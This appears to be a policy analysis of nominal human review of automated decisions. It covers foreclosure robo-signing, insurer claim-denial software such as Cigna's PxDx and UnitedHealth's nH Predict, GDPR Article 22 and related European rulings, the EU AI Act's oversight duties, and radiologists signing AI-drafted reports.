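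Jeffrey Stephan led a document team in Pennsylvania for GMAC Mortgage, whose parent company became Ally Financial. His job was to read foreclosure papers and check that they were accurate and legally justified, according to ABA Journal's *Ally Employee's Admission Could Pave Way to Nationwide Foreclosure Challenges*. He signed about 10,000 of them a month, or about one a minute in a 40-hour week, and admitted that he did not read them. In the *Deposition of Beth Ann Cottrell*, an employee of Chase's mortgage business testified that its managers together signed about 18,000 documents a month.

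Suppose a proper check of one loan file takes half an hour. Checking 10,000 files a month would then take 5,000 hours, or about 30 full-time employees instead of one. The company would have gained little by paying them, because a wrong figure in an uncontested case would almost never be discovered. But it could not get a judgment without an affidavit. In the earlier cost comparison, a nominal reviewer was the cheapest option under these conditions.

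### How two depositions stopped foreclosures in 23 states

In the *Deposition of Jeffrey Stephan* (2009), a lawyer questioned Stephan under oath for an hour and a half on 10 December, before trial in a Florida foreclosure case. Thomas Cox, a retired lawyer who had once worked for lenders, followed up on the deposition as a volunteer for a legal aid group in Maine. A court had already approved the foreclosure of his client's home and only had to settle how much she owed, according to ABA Journal's *Humble Maine Home, Ex-Lender Lawyer at Epicenter of Storm Over Defective Docs*. Cox questioned Stephan in June 2010 and got the same admission.

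Cox shared the transcript with other lawyers who defended homeowners, and one of them posted it on a blog, calling Stephan the "New Robo Signer". Mother Jones (2010) reports that GMAC then replaced its local lawyer with a larger firm, which accused Cox of breaking Maine's court rules by distributing the documents. By then, any borrower whose file contained Stephan's signature could use the testimony. Stephan signed 10,000 documents a month, so a few hours of questioning had cast doubt on more than 100,000 documents a year.

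In September 2010 GMAC suspended evictions and sales of foreclosed homes in 23 states, according to Mainebiz's *Finding a door*. Other large lenders announced similar pauses within weeks, and attorneys general from every state opened a joint investigation. Connecticut's attorney general called GMAC's conduct "a potential fraud on the court", as National Mortgage Professional's *Attorneys General Continue Attacks on GMAC's Robo-Signer* reports.

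A Florida court had already sanctioned GMAC in 2006 over an affidavit whose signer lacked personal knowledge, but the company kept signing affidavits in bulk. A penalty in one case costs far less than 30 salaries. In 2010, by contrast, lawyers could use the same testimony in thousands of cases at once.

In February 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers, the companies that collect payments and handle foreclosures, settled with the federal government and 49 states for about $25 billion. Roughly $20 billion was relief for borrowers, such as reduced debts and cheaper refinancing. The rest was cash, including about $1.5 billion for people who had lost their homes. The settlement covered other abuses besides the false affidavits, including mishandled requests for lower payments.

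### Whether anyone read the files afterwards

The settlement required each affidavit to be based on the signer's own review of reliable records. It also barred servicers from paying employees in ways that encouraged haste over care. An independent monitor oversaw tests on samples of loans, including checks of whether affidavits were accurate and properly prepared. These terms expired after three and a half years. Separate federal rules that took effect in January 2014 remain in force. They generally bar servicers from starting a foreclosure until a loan is more than 120 days overdue, and require them to have procedures for filing accurate documents in court.

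But an affidavit can be accurate even if nobody read the file. A servicer with a better database could pass an accuracy test while its signers approved whatever was on the screen. Oversight would still be nominal, but fewer people would face a wrong claim, so it could be an improvement on 2009.

In October 2010, New York's courts began requiring the lender's lawyer to affirm that someone had checked the papers. This added a second signature, but from a person who could lose a licence to practise. Many lenders' lawyers then left cases unfinished for months without filing the affirmation, which suggests that they took it more seriously than Stephan's employer had taken his oath.

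In 2011, federal regulators ordered 14 mortgage servicers to hire outside consultants to re-examine foreclosures from the previous two years. By January 2013 the consultants had cost nearly $2 billion, and the regulators ended most of the work unfinished and had the servicers pay borrowers instead. The consultants examined far more than affidavits, so their fees do not show what a routine check would cost.

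In debt collection, where law firms also sue in bulk, lawyers kept signing with little review after the foreclosure scandal. In *Bock v. Pressler & Pressler*, a federal judge in New Jersey found in 2014 that a lawyer had spent about four seconds reviewing a lawsuit before his firm filed it. An appeals court later set the judgment aside because of a question about the borrower's right to sue. Mortgage servicers had to make their documents more accurate, but it is unclear how often a person reads the file before signing.

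### How Cigna's doctors denied claims in bulk

Many states require a doctor employed by the insurer, known as a medical director, to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. California calls for a "thorough, fair and objective investigation". In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna had met the requirement for a doctor's review. Its system, PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", lists the diagnoses for which Cigna will pay for each test. Software checks the test and diagnosis codes on each bill against this list. Cigna pays the claims that match, and the rest go into batches of denials that a medical director signs together.

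PxDx applies a fixed rule and does not learn from data, so it is not AI in the sense people usually mean today, but it raises the same question of whether doctors review what they sign. According to Cigna's records, its doctors used PxDx to deny over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or 100 hours in total. At four minutes per claim, the work would have taken 20,000 hours, which is full-time work for about 60 doctors over those two months. One former Cigna doctor described the job as "click and submit" and said 50 denials took ten seconds.

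Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed the system, said it saved money because a conventional denial passed through a nurse and a doctor and could cost a few hundred dollars. Cigna had therefore found it cheaper to pay every bill for inexpensive tests. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It estimated that it would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial, which was less than a conventional review would have cost.

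The batch signature therefore replaced payment without review, not a doctor's careful reading. If regulators had required a real review of every denial, Cigna would probably have gone back to paying most of these bills. Patients who needed the tests would have benefited, but Cigna's customers would also have paid for useless ones. Muney says the list targeted unnecessary or even harmful care.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a $350 blood test that confirmed the vitamin D deficiency his doctor suspected, but Cigna refused to pay for it. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would find it hard to comply with state law. A former Cigna executive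 said the company's lawyers had approved the idea, although its planners had thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone".

### Cigna's reply

Cigna called ProPublica's reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them. It later published an eight-point defence, some of which is consistent with what ProPublica found.

| Cigna's point | Other evidence |
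|---|---|
| PxDx speeds up payment for common, cheap tests, and a physician can appeal a denial or resubmit the claim with a new code | A former executive says Cigna used to pay all these claims |
| The check comes after treatment, so nobody is denied care | Correct for that treatment, though an unexpected bill may put a patient off the next one |
| It covers only about 50 low-cost procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D tests | Former employees also describe tests that typically cost a few hundred dollars |
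| Cigna automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims it checks this way, and the denials are under 1 per cent of all its claims | This fits ProPublica's count: 300,000 denials would be 6 per cent of 5 million claims |
| Most patients pay nothing extra, because providers in Cigna's network should not bill them | Van Terheyden received a bill for $350 |
| The software matches codes and involves no algorithms, AI or machine learning | It is not a learned model, but a matching rule is an algorithm in the ordinary sense |
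| Medicare uses a similar process, and Cigna's medical directors review claims whose codes don't match | ProPublica reports that Medicare's automatic system rejects miscoded claims but does not judge medical need; Muney says no doctor or nurse reviews PxDx denials |
| Savings go to clients and not to Cigna's profits, and medical directors have no incentive to deny | Muney is certain that PxDx helped Cigna's profits; the company sent doctors monthly scorecards of cases handled |

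The legal dispute depends on the seventh point. If a medical director reviews each mismatch, Cigna needs to explain how that takes 1.2 seconds, and it did not answer ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers. If a mismatch is only a coding problem, a doctor adds nothing and Cigna could cite the coding problem in the letter. But Cigna told van Terheyden in its letter that the test was "not medically necessary", which is a medical judgement, and a doctor signed the letter.

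Cigna also timed its doctors on the cases they did open. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024), a later ProPublica article, reports that the company's dashboards in early 2022 allowed four minutes for a request for advance approval and four and a half for a decision about hospital discharge. Debby Day, a medical director, kept finding mistakes in the files that nurses had prepared. In one, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day corrected it and avoided an almost certain denial. Cigna could measure her speed more easily than the errors she caught, and she says her managers told her to work faster or risk being fired.

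### The lawsuits against Cigna and UnitedHealth

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed part of the case but let the rest continue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). He agreed with Cigna that three of the patients had no standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, as InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports. This suggests a practical difficulty for patients, who can't tell from a letter how the insurer reached its decision.

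By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Lawyers had begun questioning Cigna employees for this case and a parallel one in Connecticut. The parties proposed that the patients ask the court by 29 October 2026 for permission to represent everyone affected. The schedule then in force set the trial for the end of November 2027.

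The suit against UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, which its subsidiary naviHealth uses for patients who need nursing care after a hospital stay. The tool predicts how many days of care a patient will need by comparing the patient with about six million others in a database, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* by the insurance critic Wendell Potter (2026). The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care.

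UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides anything, and its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) calls it a "care support tool". About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and similar professionals, can approve care but cannot refuse it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, who are licensed physicians and decide each case individually. On this account, a person with full authority makes every denial.

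But formal authority can mean little if managers punish people for using it. Potter cites internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1 per cent of the days nH Predict projected. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. A doctor in that system might read the whole file and still have little freedom to disagree. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota has not yet determined which account is right. Its March *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to disclose how it evaluated, paid and disciplined its coordinators and medical directors. The company must also produce documents on whether it designed the tool to replace physicians' decisions, but it can withhold the source code and data.

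The order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase could have come from nH Predict, naviHealth's other practices, or both.

Federal Medicare law displaced several of the patients' state-law claims, but their claim for breach of contract survived because UnitedHealth had stated in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the patients argue that they overpaid for a review they did not get. If a court accepts this, they could recover money for the missing review without proving that each denial was medically wrong. Nominal review would then be expensive even for an insurer whose software was usually right. An insurer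 could respond by removing the promise of a physician's decision from its plan documents, where the law allows.

Such a ruling is still some way off. In May 2026 the magistrate judge set 31 December as the deadline for the patients to seek class-action status and December 2027 as the date to be ready for trial (Elkins, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). In September she asked both sides to propose later dates and let UnitedHealth amend its defence (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). UnitedHealth wanted to argue that courts should not second-guess insurance prices filed with regulators. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit.

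### Why appeals hide what depositions revealed

A patient who appeals an insurance denial can win only that claim. Van Terheyden eventually got his $350 paid, but he learned nothing about PxDx from the appeal, and nobody questioned the doctor who had signed his letter. ProPublica learned of the 1.2 seconds only because it obtained internal records. Stephan, by contrast, signed a sworn document that went into a public court file, and any opposing lawyer could ask him how he had produced it.

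Few patients appeal. Cigna estimated that 5 per cent would contest a PxDx denial, which would be 15,000 of the 300,000. If 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded, Cigna would reverse 12,000 denials, and nobody would look again at the other 285,000. Those would include another 57,000 errors if 20 per cent were wrong, a quarter of the rate among appealed denials. If 5 per cent of patients wrongly refused a $350 test appealed and won, Cigna would pay an average of $17.50 per wrongful refusal, plus the cost of handling the appeals.

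The same arithmetic undermines the most quoted figure about nH Predict, its "90% error rate". The lawsuit alleges that about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed their denials and that about 90 per cent of those appeals succeeded. Out of 10,000 denials, that means about 20 appeals and 18 reversals. These figures don't show how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate is probably well below 90 per cent.

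Potter reports that patients across all Medicare Advantage plans appealed about 12 per cent of refusals of advance approval in 2023 and won more than 80 per cent of those appeals. So insurers or reviewers eventually found that at least one refusal in eleven was wrong. That is enough to justify checking the rest, although it does not show how often a doctor had read the file.

### What the new state laws require

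California passed the first well-known law on the subject, SB 1120, in 2024. It covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so Cigna could not avoid it by arguing that PxDx is only simple sorting. Several states passed similar laws in 2025.

| Law | What the insurer must do | How a regulator could check |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 (2024) | A qualified professional decides medical necessity by "reviewing and considering" the patient's history and circumstances | The state can inspect the tool; the insurer must review its performance periodically |
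| Arizona HB 2175 (2025) | A medical director reviews each denial individually and uses independent medical judgement | No specific record of the review |
| Texas SB 815 (2025) | Automated systems may not make a denial "wholly or partly" | The state can audit the insurer's use of the system at any time |
| Nebraska LB 77 (2025) | AI may not be the "sole basis" for a denial | The insurer must disclose its use of AI |

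Nebraska's wording would do the most to entrench review in name only. An insurer can argue that AI was not the sole basis for a denial if a doctor approved it, however quickly. The doctor's signature is then legally useful to the insurer, even though the law doesn't require anyone to read the file. Insurers that build their software around an "approve" button would also have a reason to oppose a stricter rule later.

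The California and Arizona laws describe a real review, and a doctor who signed 50 denials in ten seconds would plainly break either one. But states already required medical directors to examine claims while PxDx was in use, and those rules did not prevent its use. None of the four laws requires insurers to report how long doctors spend on denials or whether they open the records. Unless a regulator looks for this evidence, a signature from a careless insurer can look the same as one from a careful insurer. Texas limits the software most, but its ban leaves room for dispute over whether software "partly" makes a decision or only supports one. UnitedHealth is already in that dispute in Minnesota.

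State laws also leave out many patients. Federal law largely exempts self-funded employer health plans from these laws, and those plans cover most American workers who get insurance through their jobs. Federal law also overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage. Since 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to consider each patient's circumstances, and a qualified professional must review any denial made on medical grounds.

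Cigna's scorecards show that an insurer may already collect some of the missing evidence. A state could require insurers to report the time spent on each denial, though doctors could meet a minimum time by leaving a file open while doing something else. Independent doctors could provide a better test by re-examining a random sample of denials, including those nobody appealed. A sample of 400 would estimate the share they disagree with to within about five percentage points. At $300 a review, it would cost $120,000, or 40 cents for each of the 300,000 claims Cigna denied in two months. Doctors sometimes disagree about what a patient needs, so some reversals would reflect differences of opinion rather than carelessness. But an insurer would no longer benefit when patients didn't appeal, and a regulator could allow automatic denials where the sample showed they were accurate.

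## European laws that require a human in the decision

European privacy law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, whereas the American rules on foreclosures and insurance denials required someone to sign. A firm can try to escape the European restriction by adding a person, so the restriction's effect depends on how much that person has to do. Since 2023, courts and lawmakers have made it harder to satisfy the law by having someone simply approve the machine's output.

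### How Article 22 made a token reviewer useful

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. A firm may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. A firm that relies on a contract or on consent must let people give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. It must also tell them that the decision is automated and explain the logic involved. Fines for a breach can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

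All of these duties apply only when a decision is "solely" automated. If an employee approves each output, the firm can argue that the decision was not solely automated, and that the firm therefore needs no exception and owes no explanation. In the earlier cost comparison, the expense of complying with Article 22 is part of *B*, the cost of having no human.

Suppose a lender decides 100,000 applications a year. An employee who approves each in five seconds needs about 140 hours, while a proper ten-minute check of each would take almost 17,000 hours. If the lender openly lets the machine decide and 2 per cent of applicants ask for a person to review the decision, ten-minute reviews would take about 330 hours. Open automation therefore takes little labour, but the lender must first qualify for an exception and then explain its system to people who may challenge it. Five-second approvals avoid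 both requirements for as long as courts accept them.

Before the GDPR took effect, Europe's data protection authorities warned in guidance that firms could not avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. But guidance does not bind courts, and Article 22 does not define "solely".

### Uber, Ola and SCHUFA

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this reasoning on 4 April 2023. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software flagged signs of fraud. The drivers, most of whom worked in Britain, sued in the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters. Uber replied that employees in a specialist team had reviewed each case, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. The appeal court, however, ruled that Uber had failed to show that its employees' role was more than symbolic, because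 it had not explained their qualifications and nobody had talked to the drivers before deciding.

The court expected Uber to prove that the review was real. The drivers had no access to Uber's internal records, so they could not have proved that it wasn't. In related rulings the same day, the court ordered Uber and the ride-hailing company Ola to explain automated decisions about drivers' work, and it did not accept trade secrecy as a reason to refuse altogether.

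In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice dealt with a different way around Article 22, in which one company calculates a score and another makes the formal decision. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, gives lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that the lender had made the decision. If that argument had succeeded, the woman would have had no one to ask, because the lender had never seen the formula and could not explain it.

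The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. Article 22 therefore still applies to the score when a bank employee makes the final decision but turns down everyone with a low score.

The judgment leaves national courts to decide what counts as "strongly". A lender could ask its staff to note another reason beside each refusal and then argue that the score was only one factor. A court could test this by comparing applicants who have similar finances but different scores. If nearly everyone below some score is refused whatever else is in the file, the noted reasons have little effect on the decisions.

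For drivers and couriers, EU lawmakers have gone further than Article 22. The Platform Work Directive, which member states must write into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to take any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. It also protects the people who oversee the software from dismissal or discipline for doing that job. A rule that only requires overseers to have authority would not give them this protection. According to the lawsuit against UnitedHealth, staff there had the authority to depart from the tool's predictions but risked punishment if they did.

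### Britain's new test and the proposals in Brussels

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether there was such involvement must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision.

The Act also permits most automated decisions, provided that the firm tells people about them and lets them respond, reach a human and contest the result. The old restriction remains mainly for sensitive data, such as health records. A token reviewer is thus less likely to satisfy the law, and firms lose much of the incentive that Article 22 gave them to employ one. However, people also lose the general protection against automated decisions and must rely on asking for a human afterwards. Ministers can make regulations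 on what counts as meaningful involvement, so a future government could lower the standard without a new Act.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Part of the dispute is over when an automated decision is "necessary" for a contract. On a strict reading, it is never necessary if a human could have made the decision instead. The Commission wanted the law to state that a human's ability to make the decision does not stop a firm from automating it.

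The member states' first compromise, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dropped the proposed change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In June, the Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) restored a reworded explanation of the change, which opens with the person's right not to be subject to an automated decision but keeps the Commission's reading of "necessary". Governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, and Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Until the two sides agree on a text, Article 22 remains as it was in 2018.

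If the Commission's reading became law, more lenders could automate decisions openly and drop the five-second human approvals. Whether applicants would benefit depends on how many use their right to human review. Cigna expected 5 per cent of patients to contest a denial. If applicants contested refusals at the same rate, 95 per cent of automated refusals would go unreviewed, though a five-second approval is not a real review either.

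### Poland's profiling of the unemployed

Poland's job centres show that a reviewer's formal power can matter little. Software there sorted unemployed people into three profiles. It estimated each person's "employment potential" from registration data and, by HIIG's count, another 15 data points from the interview.

| Profile | Whom it was meant for | Share of the unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| I | People ready for work who needed little help | 2% |
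| II | People who needed support, such as training | 65% |
| III | People furthest from the labour market | 33% |

According to Privacy International's *Poland profiles unemployed to determine access to job search assistance*, the profiles determined access to programmes including vocational training, apprenticeships and activation allowances. People in the third profile could get very few of them. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska conclude in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the tool excluded many unemployed people from these programmes and left them no right of appeal.

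Officially, the clerk made the final decision and could change the profile. Clerks changed it in about 0.58 per cent of cases, or roughly one in 170. An accurate system would need few changes, but if 5 per cent of profiles were wrong, the clerks fixed at most about one error in nine.

Researchers and campaigners said the rate was low because clerks had little time for each person, some feared having to justify a change to their superiors, and some thought the computer was more objective than they were. The official figure may miss some of the clerks' influence, because a clerk who understood the scoring could have steered the answers during the interview so that the computer produced the profile the clerk wanted, with no change on record.

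The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, collected statistics from 100 labour offices, interviewed officials and unemployed people, and called for a right of appeal. Poland's ombudsman, the Commissioner for Human Rights, asked the Constitutional Tribunal to strike down the rules because they let the state use personal data without adequate guarantees, according to *The Commissioner's application to the Constitutional Tribunal*. The Supreme Audit Office also criticised the system, and many job centres found it of little use.

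The Tribunal ruled against the government in June 2018 because Parliament had let a minister specify by regulation which data the profiling would use, and the constitution requires an act of parliament for that. The Tribunal did not decide whether the clerks' review was real or whether the scoring was fair.

Parliament abolished profiling in 2019, though it could have answered the ruling by copying the minister's list into a statute, which would have left the clerks approving profiles as before. The auditors' findings probably made abolition easier, because few people in the job centres had a reason to defend the system. The state also owned the software and ran the scheme under one law, so it had no competitors, insurers or customers to coordinate. A private arrangement in which staff changed the software's decisions at the same rate could be much harder to end.

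### What the AI Act asks of the reviewer

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets stricter rules for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of them, including systems that select job applicants, assess creditworthiness or decide who receives public benefits. The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override a result and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months. Breaching either article can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

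Under Article 22 of the GDPR, adding a human reviewer could take a decision outside the restriction, but under the AI Act a system on the high-risk list generally stays high-risk even when someone reviews its output. The Act exempts systems that do not materially influence a decision, such as those that only prepare files. A firm might claim an exemption by pointing to its reviewer, but *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* notes that the Commission's draft guidelines reject this if the reviewer cannot in fact overturn the output. A listed system that profiles people cannot use these exemptions, so a new version of the Polish tool would very likely be high-risk even if clerks approved its results.

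The harder problem is to find out whether the reviewer does anything.

| Duty | What a regulator can readily see | What it can't see from the paperwork |
|---|---|---|
| Assign a person | An appointment or job description | Whether the person opens the files |
| Train the person | Courses and certificates | How many errors the person would find |
| Give authority to override | A written policy and a count of overrides | Whether managers punish people who override |
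| Warn of automation bias | Warnings on the screen and in training | Whether the warnings change anyone's decisions |
| Keep logs | The system's activity | What the reviewer read or considered |

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* is too pessimistic in concluding that a regulator can verify the reviewer's ability no better than a client can. A regulator can demand documents and logs, while a client sees only the finished work. If the logs record when each file was opened and approved, a regulator can find the two-second approvals in an afternoon. But the Act does not clearly require most systems to record this. Its most specific logging rules apply to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where the log must record who verified each match. Neither article requires seeded test cases, which would reveal far more about a reviewer's ability than a certificate.

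For those biometric systems, the Act generally also requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. How much the second person helps depends on whether the two tend to miss the same false matches. If each catches half of them and they work independently, a quarter get through, but if both trust the machine for the same reason, close to half could get through.

In *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody has explained how to carry out the duty or enforce it. The Act does provide for enforcement, but her point about how to carry out the duty is fair. She cites a report that several contractors paid by OpenAI to grade its models' answers lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. An employer could have shown a regulator that it had assigned and trained every one of these contractors, even though they were using AI to do the work.

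Companies also have longer to prepare than lawmakers first intended. A separate part of the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the start of the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws, such as machinery and medical devices, now start on 2 August 2028. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, records that negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May and that Parliament adopted its position on 16 June.

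The delay gives regulators time to write down how a company should test its reviewers. It also gives companies sixteen more months to build software and routines around an "approve" button, after which they could argue that a stricter test would be too expensive.

### Who pays when oversight fails

Fines depend on a regulator noticing the problem. Lawsuits could give firms another reason to check, and in 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made some lawsuits easier to win. Someone harmed by an AI system normally has to prove that the company was at fault and that the fault caused the harm. Under the proposal, a court could have presumed part of that causal link in some cases, such as when the provider of a high-risk system had not designed it for effective human oversight. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and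 it has not offered a replacement.

The new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, covers part of the gap. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect, or its link to the harm, if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

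The directive also limits how far a manufacturer can shift the blame to a reviewer. Suppose a defective system recommends a dangerous dose of a drug and a nurse approves it. The patient can claim full compensation from the manufacturer, because a third party's mistake does not reduce its liability to the victim. The manufacturer may still try to recover some of the money from the hospital, and may argue that the system was not defective because its instructions told the nurse to check every dose. The patient could reply that the manufacturer should have expected nurses to trust a system that is nearly always right. Whether the nurse becomes a moral crumple zone will depend largely on whether courts accept that argument.

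But the directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data. It does not compensate people for a refused loan or a missed job, which are typical harms of the systems in Annex III. They can seek damages under the GDPR if a firm broke that law, or sue under national law, where they usually have to prove fault. So *L* in the earlier comparison rises for makers of physically dangerous systems but changes little for a bank.

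### Green's case for proof before deployment

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, thinks that laws of this kind wrongly assume people can tell a machine's good advice from bad and correct the bad. He reviewed 41 policies in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) and argued that all of them rely on people to do this, although experiments show that they do it badly. Some of the policies restricted decisions made solely by machine, some stressed that officials could depart from the machine's advice, and some required human involvement to be meaningful.

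If he is right, an oversight rule can be worse than having no rule. An agency that wants to use a doubtful algorithm can answer its critics by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. This makes the public more willing to accept the algorithm, although the official rarely changes anything. When something goes wrong, the official takes the blame that belongs to those who bought the system. The Polish government's position fitted this pattern, since the clerk's power to change a profile made the scoring look like only advice.

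Green would require an agency, before it starts using an algorithm, to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and to produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public could then examine the agency's case, and a democratic body would have to approve it. Under such a rule, the Polish ministry would have had to test its tool with real clerks in 2013. If the clerks had changed almost nothing in the trial, the ministry could not have cited their oversight as a safeguard.

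One reply to Green is that reviewers do more than catch errors. Rebecca Crootof and colleagues point out that people in automated systems may also be there to justify a decision, take responsibility for it or slow it down. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, treats their work as complementary to Green's. A clerk who corrects few profiles can still explain a profile to the person who received it. But part of Green's argument holds. If the clerk is there to explain, the law should say so and should not count the clerk as protection against mistakes.

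Johann Laux, whom Crick also discusses, focuses on the institution around the reviewer, including its incentives and capacity. Most reviewers have had too little time and little reason to disagree, so their failures do not show what well-supported reviewers could do. This is a good reason to keep trying, but it does not justify an agency deploying first and improving the oversight later. The argument fits Green's demand for evidence quite well.

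A stronger objection is that nobody had to show that officials decide soundly without algorithms. Suppose clerks working alone get 15 per cent of cases wrong, and an algorithm with a nominal reviewer gets 10 per cent wrong. Blocking the algorithm until someone proves the reviewer useful would mean five more wrong decisions in every hundred. The remedy is to compare the whole new arrangement with the old one in a trial, and to let the agency drop the reviewer if the reviewer adds nothing. The agency would still have to offer a good appeal, because the average error rate is little guide to who bears the remaining errors.

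A trial is also weak evidence of how carefully clerks will check in the third year of use. Clerks who know that researchers are watching will check more carefully than clerks with people waiting, and attention fades as a system proves reliable. Approval would need an expiry date and repeated tests, or it could become another formality that stays in force after the reasons for it no longer hold.

On 14 September 2026, the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published a proposal with some of these features. Its report recommends an AI bill, an independent oversight body and prior approval for high-risk systems. The committee wrote that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not meaningful involvement. It wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach a view that the system's output has not shaped. Crick, chief scientific adviser to a British government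 department but writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and time to act on that view. The government does not have to accept any of these recommendations.

Governments outside Europe have begun to write the reviewer's power into law. Vietnam's AI law, passed in December 2025, makes it a basic principle that people keep control of AI systems and can intervene in their decisions. California's privacy regulator has more specific rules, which businesses must follow for significant decisions from January 2027. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A Polish clerk who changed one profile in 170 could have met the first and last conditions, so the rule's effect will depend on how closely the regulator examines the reviewer's analysis.

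## Radiologists who sign off on AI readings

A radiologist signs nearly every scan report, even when software has already read the scan. One explanation is liability, since patients who are harmed need someone to sue and the doctor who signed is the obvious defendant. Radiology is a good field for testing this explanation because it accounts for about three-quarters of the 1,400 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by early 2026, according to Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*. Researchers have also tested how jurors judge radiologists who use AI.

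### Who reads, who signs and who gets paid

In an American hospital, a technologist takes the scan, and a radiologist interprets it and signs a report for the doctor who ordered it. Insurers typically pay a technical fee for the equipment and staff and a professional fee for the interpretation. The professional fee is the same whether the reading takes ten minutes or one. Insurers usually don't pay it when software reads the scan alone, so a hospital that let software report without a radiologist would lose that money. Federal rules also require a qualified physician to interpret mammograms.

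The FDA has cleared most imaging software as an aid to the physician. In September 2026 it cleared a chest X-ray tool from DeepHealth, built on a large general-purpose model, as "computer-aided detection", according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). Such software marks suspicious areas for a doctor to look at.

Newer products write the report itself. The FDA gave its "breakthrough" designation to Aidoc's drafting tool in June (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026) and to a similar product in November (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). The designation speeds up the agency's review but does not allow a company to sell the product. Aidoc calls its text preliminary, so a radiologist would still have to finish and sign it. But a radiologist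 can't tell from a fluent draft what it has left out, and the same is true of the AI summaries of police evidence that worried Relins and Birks.

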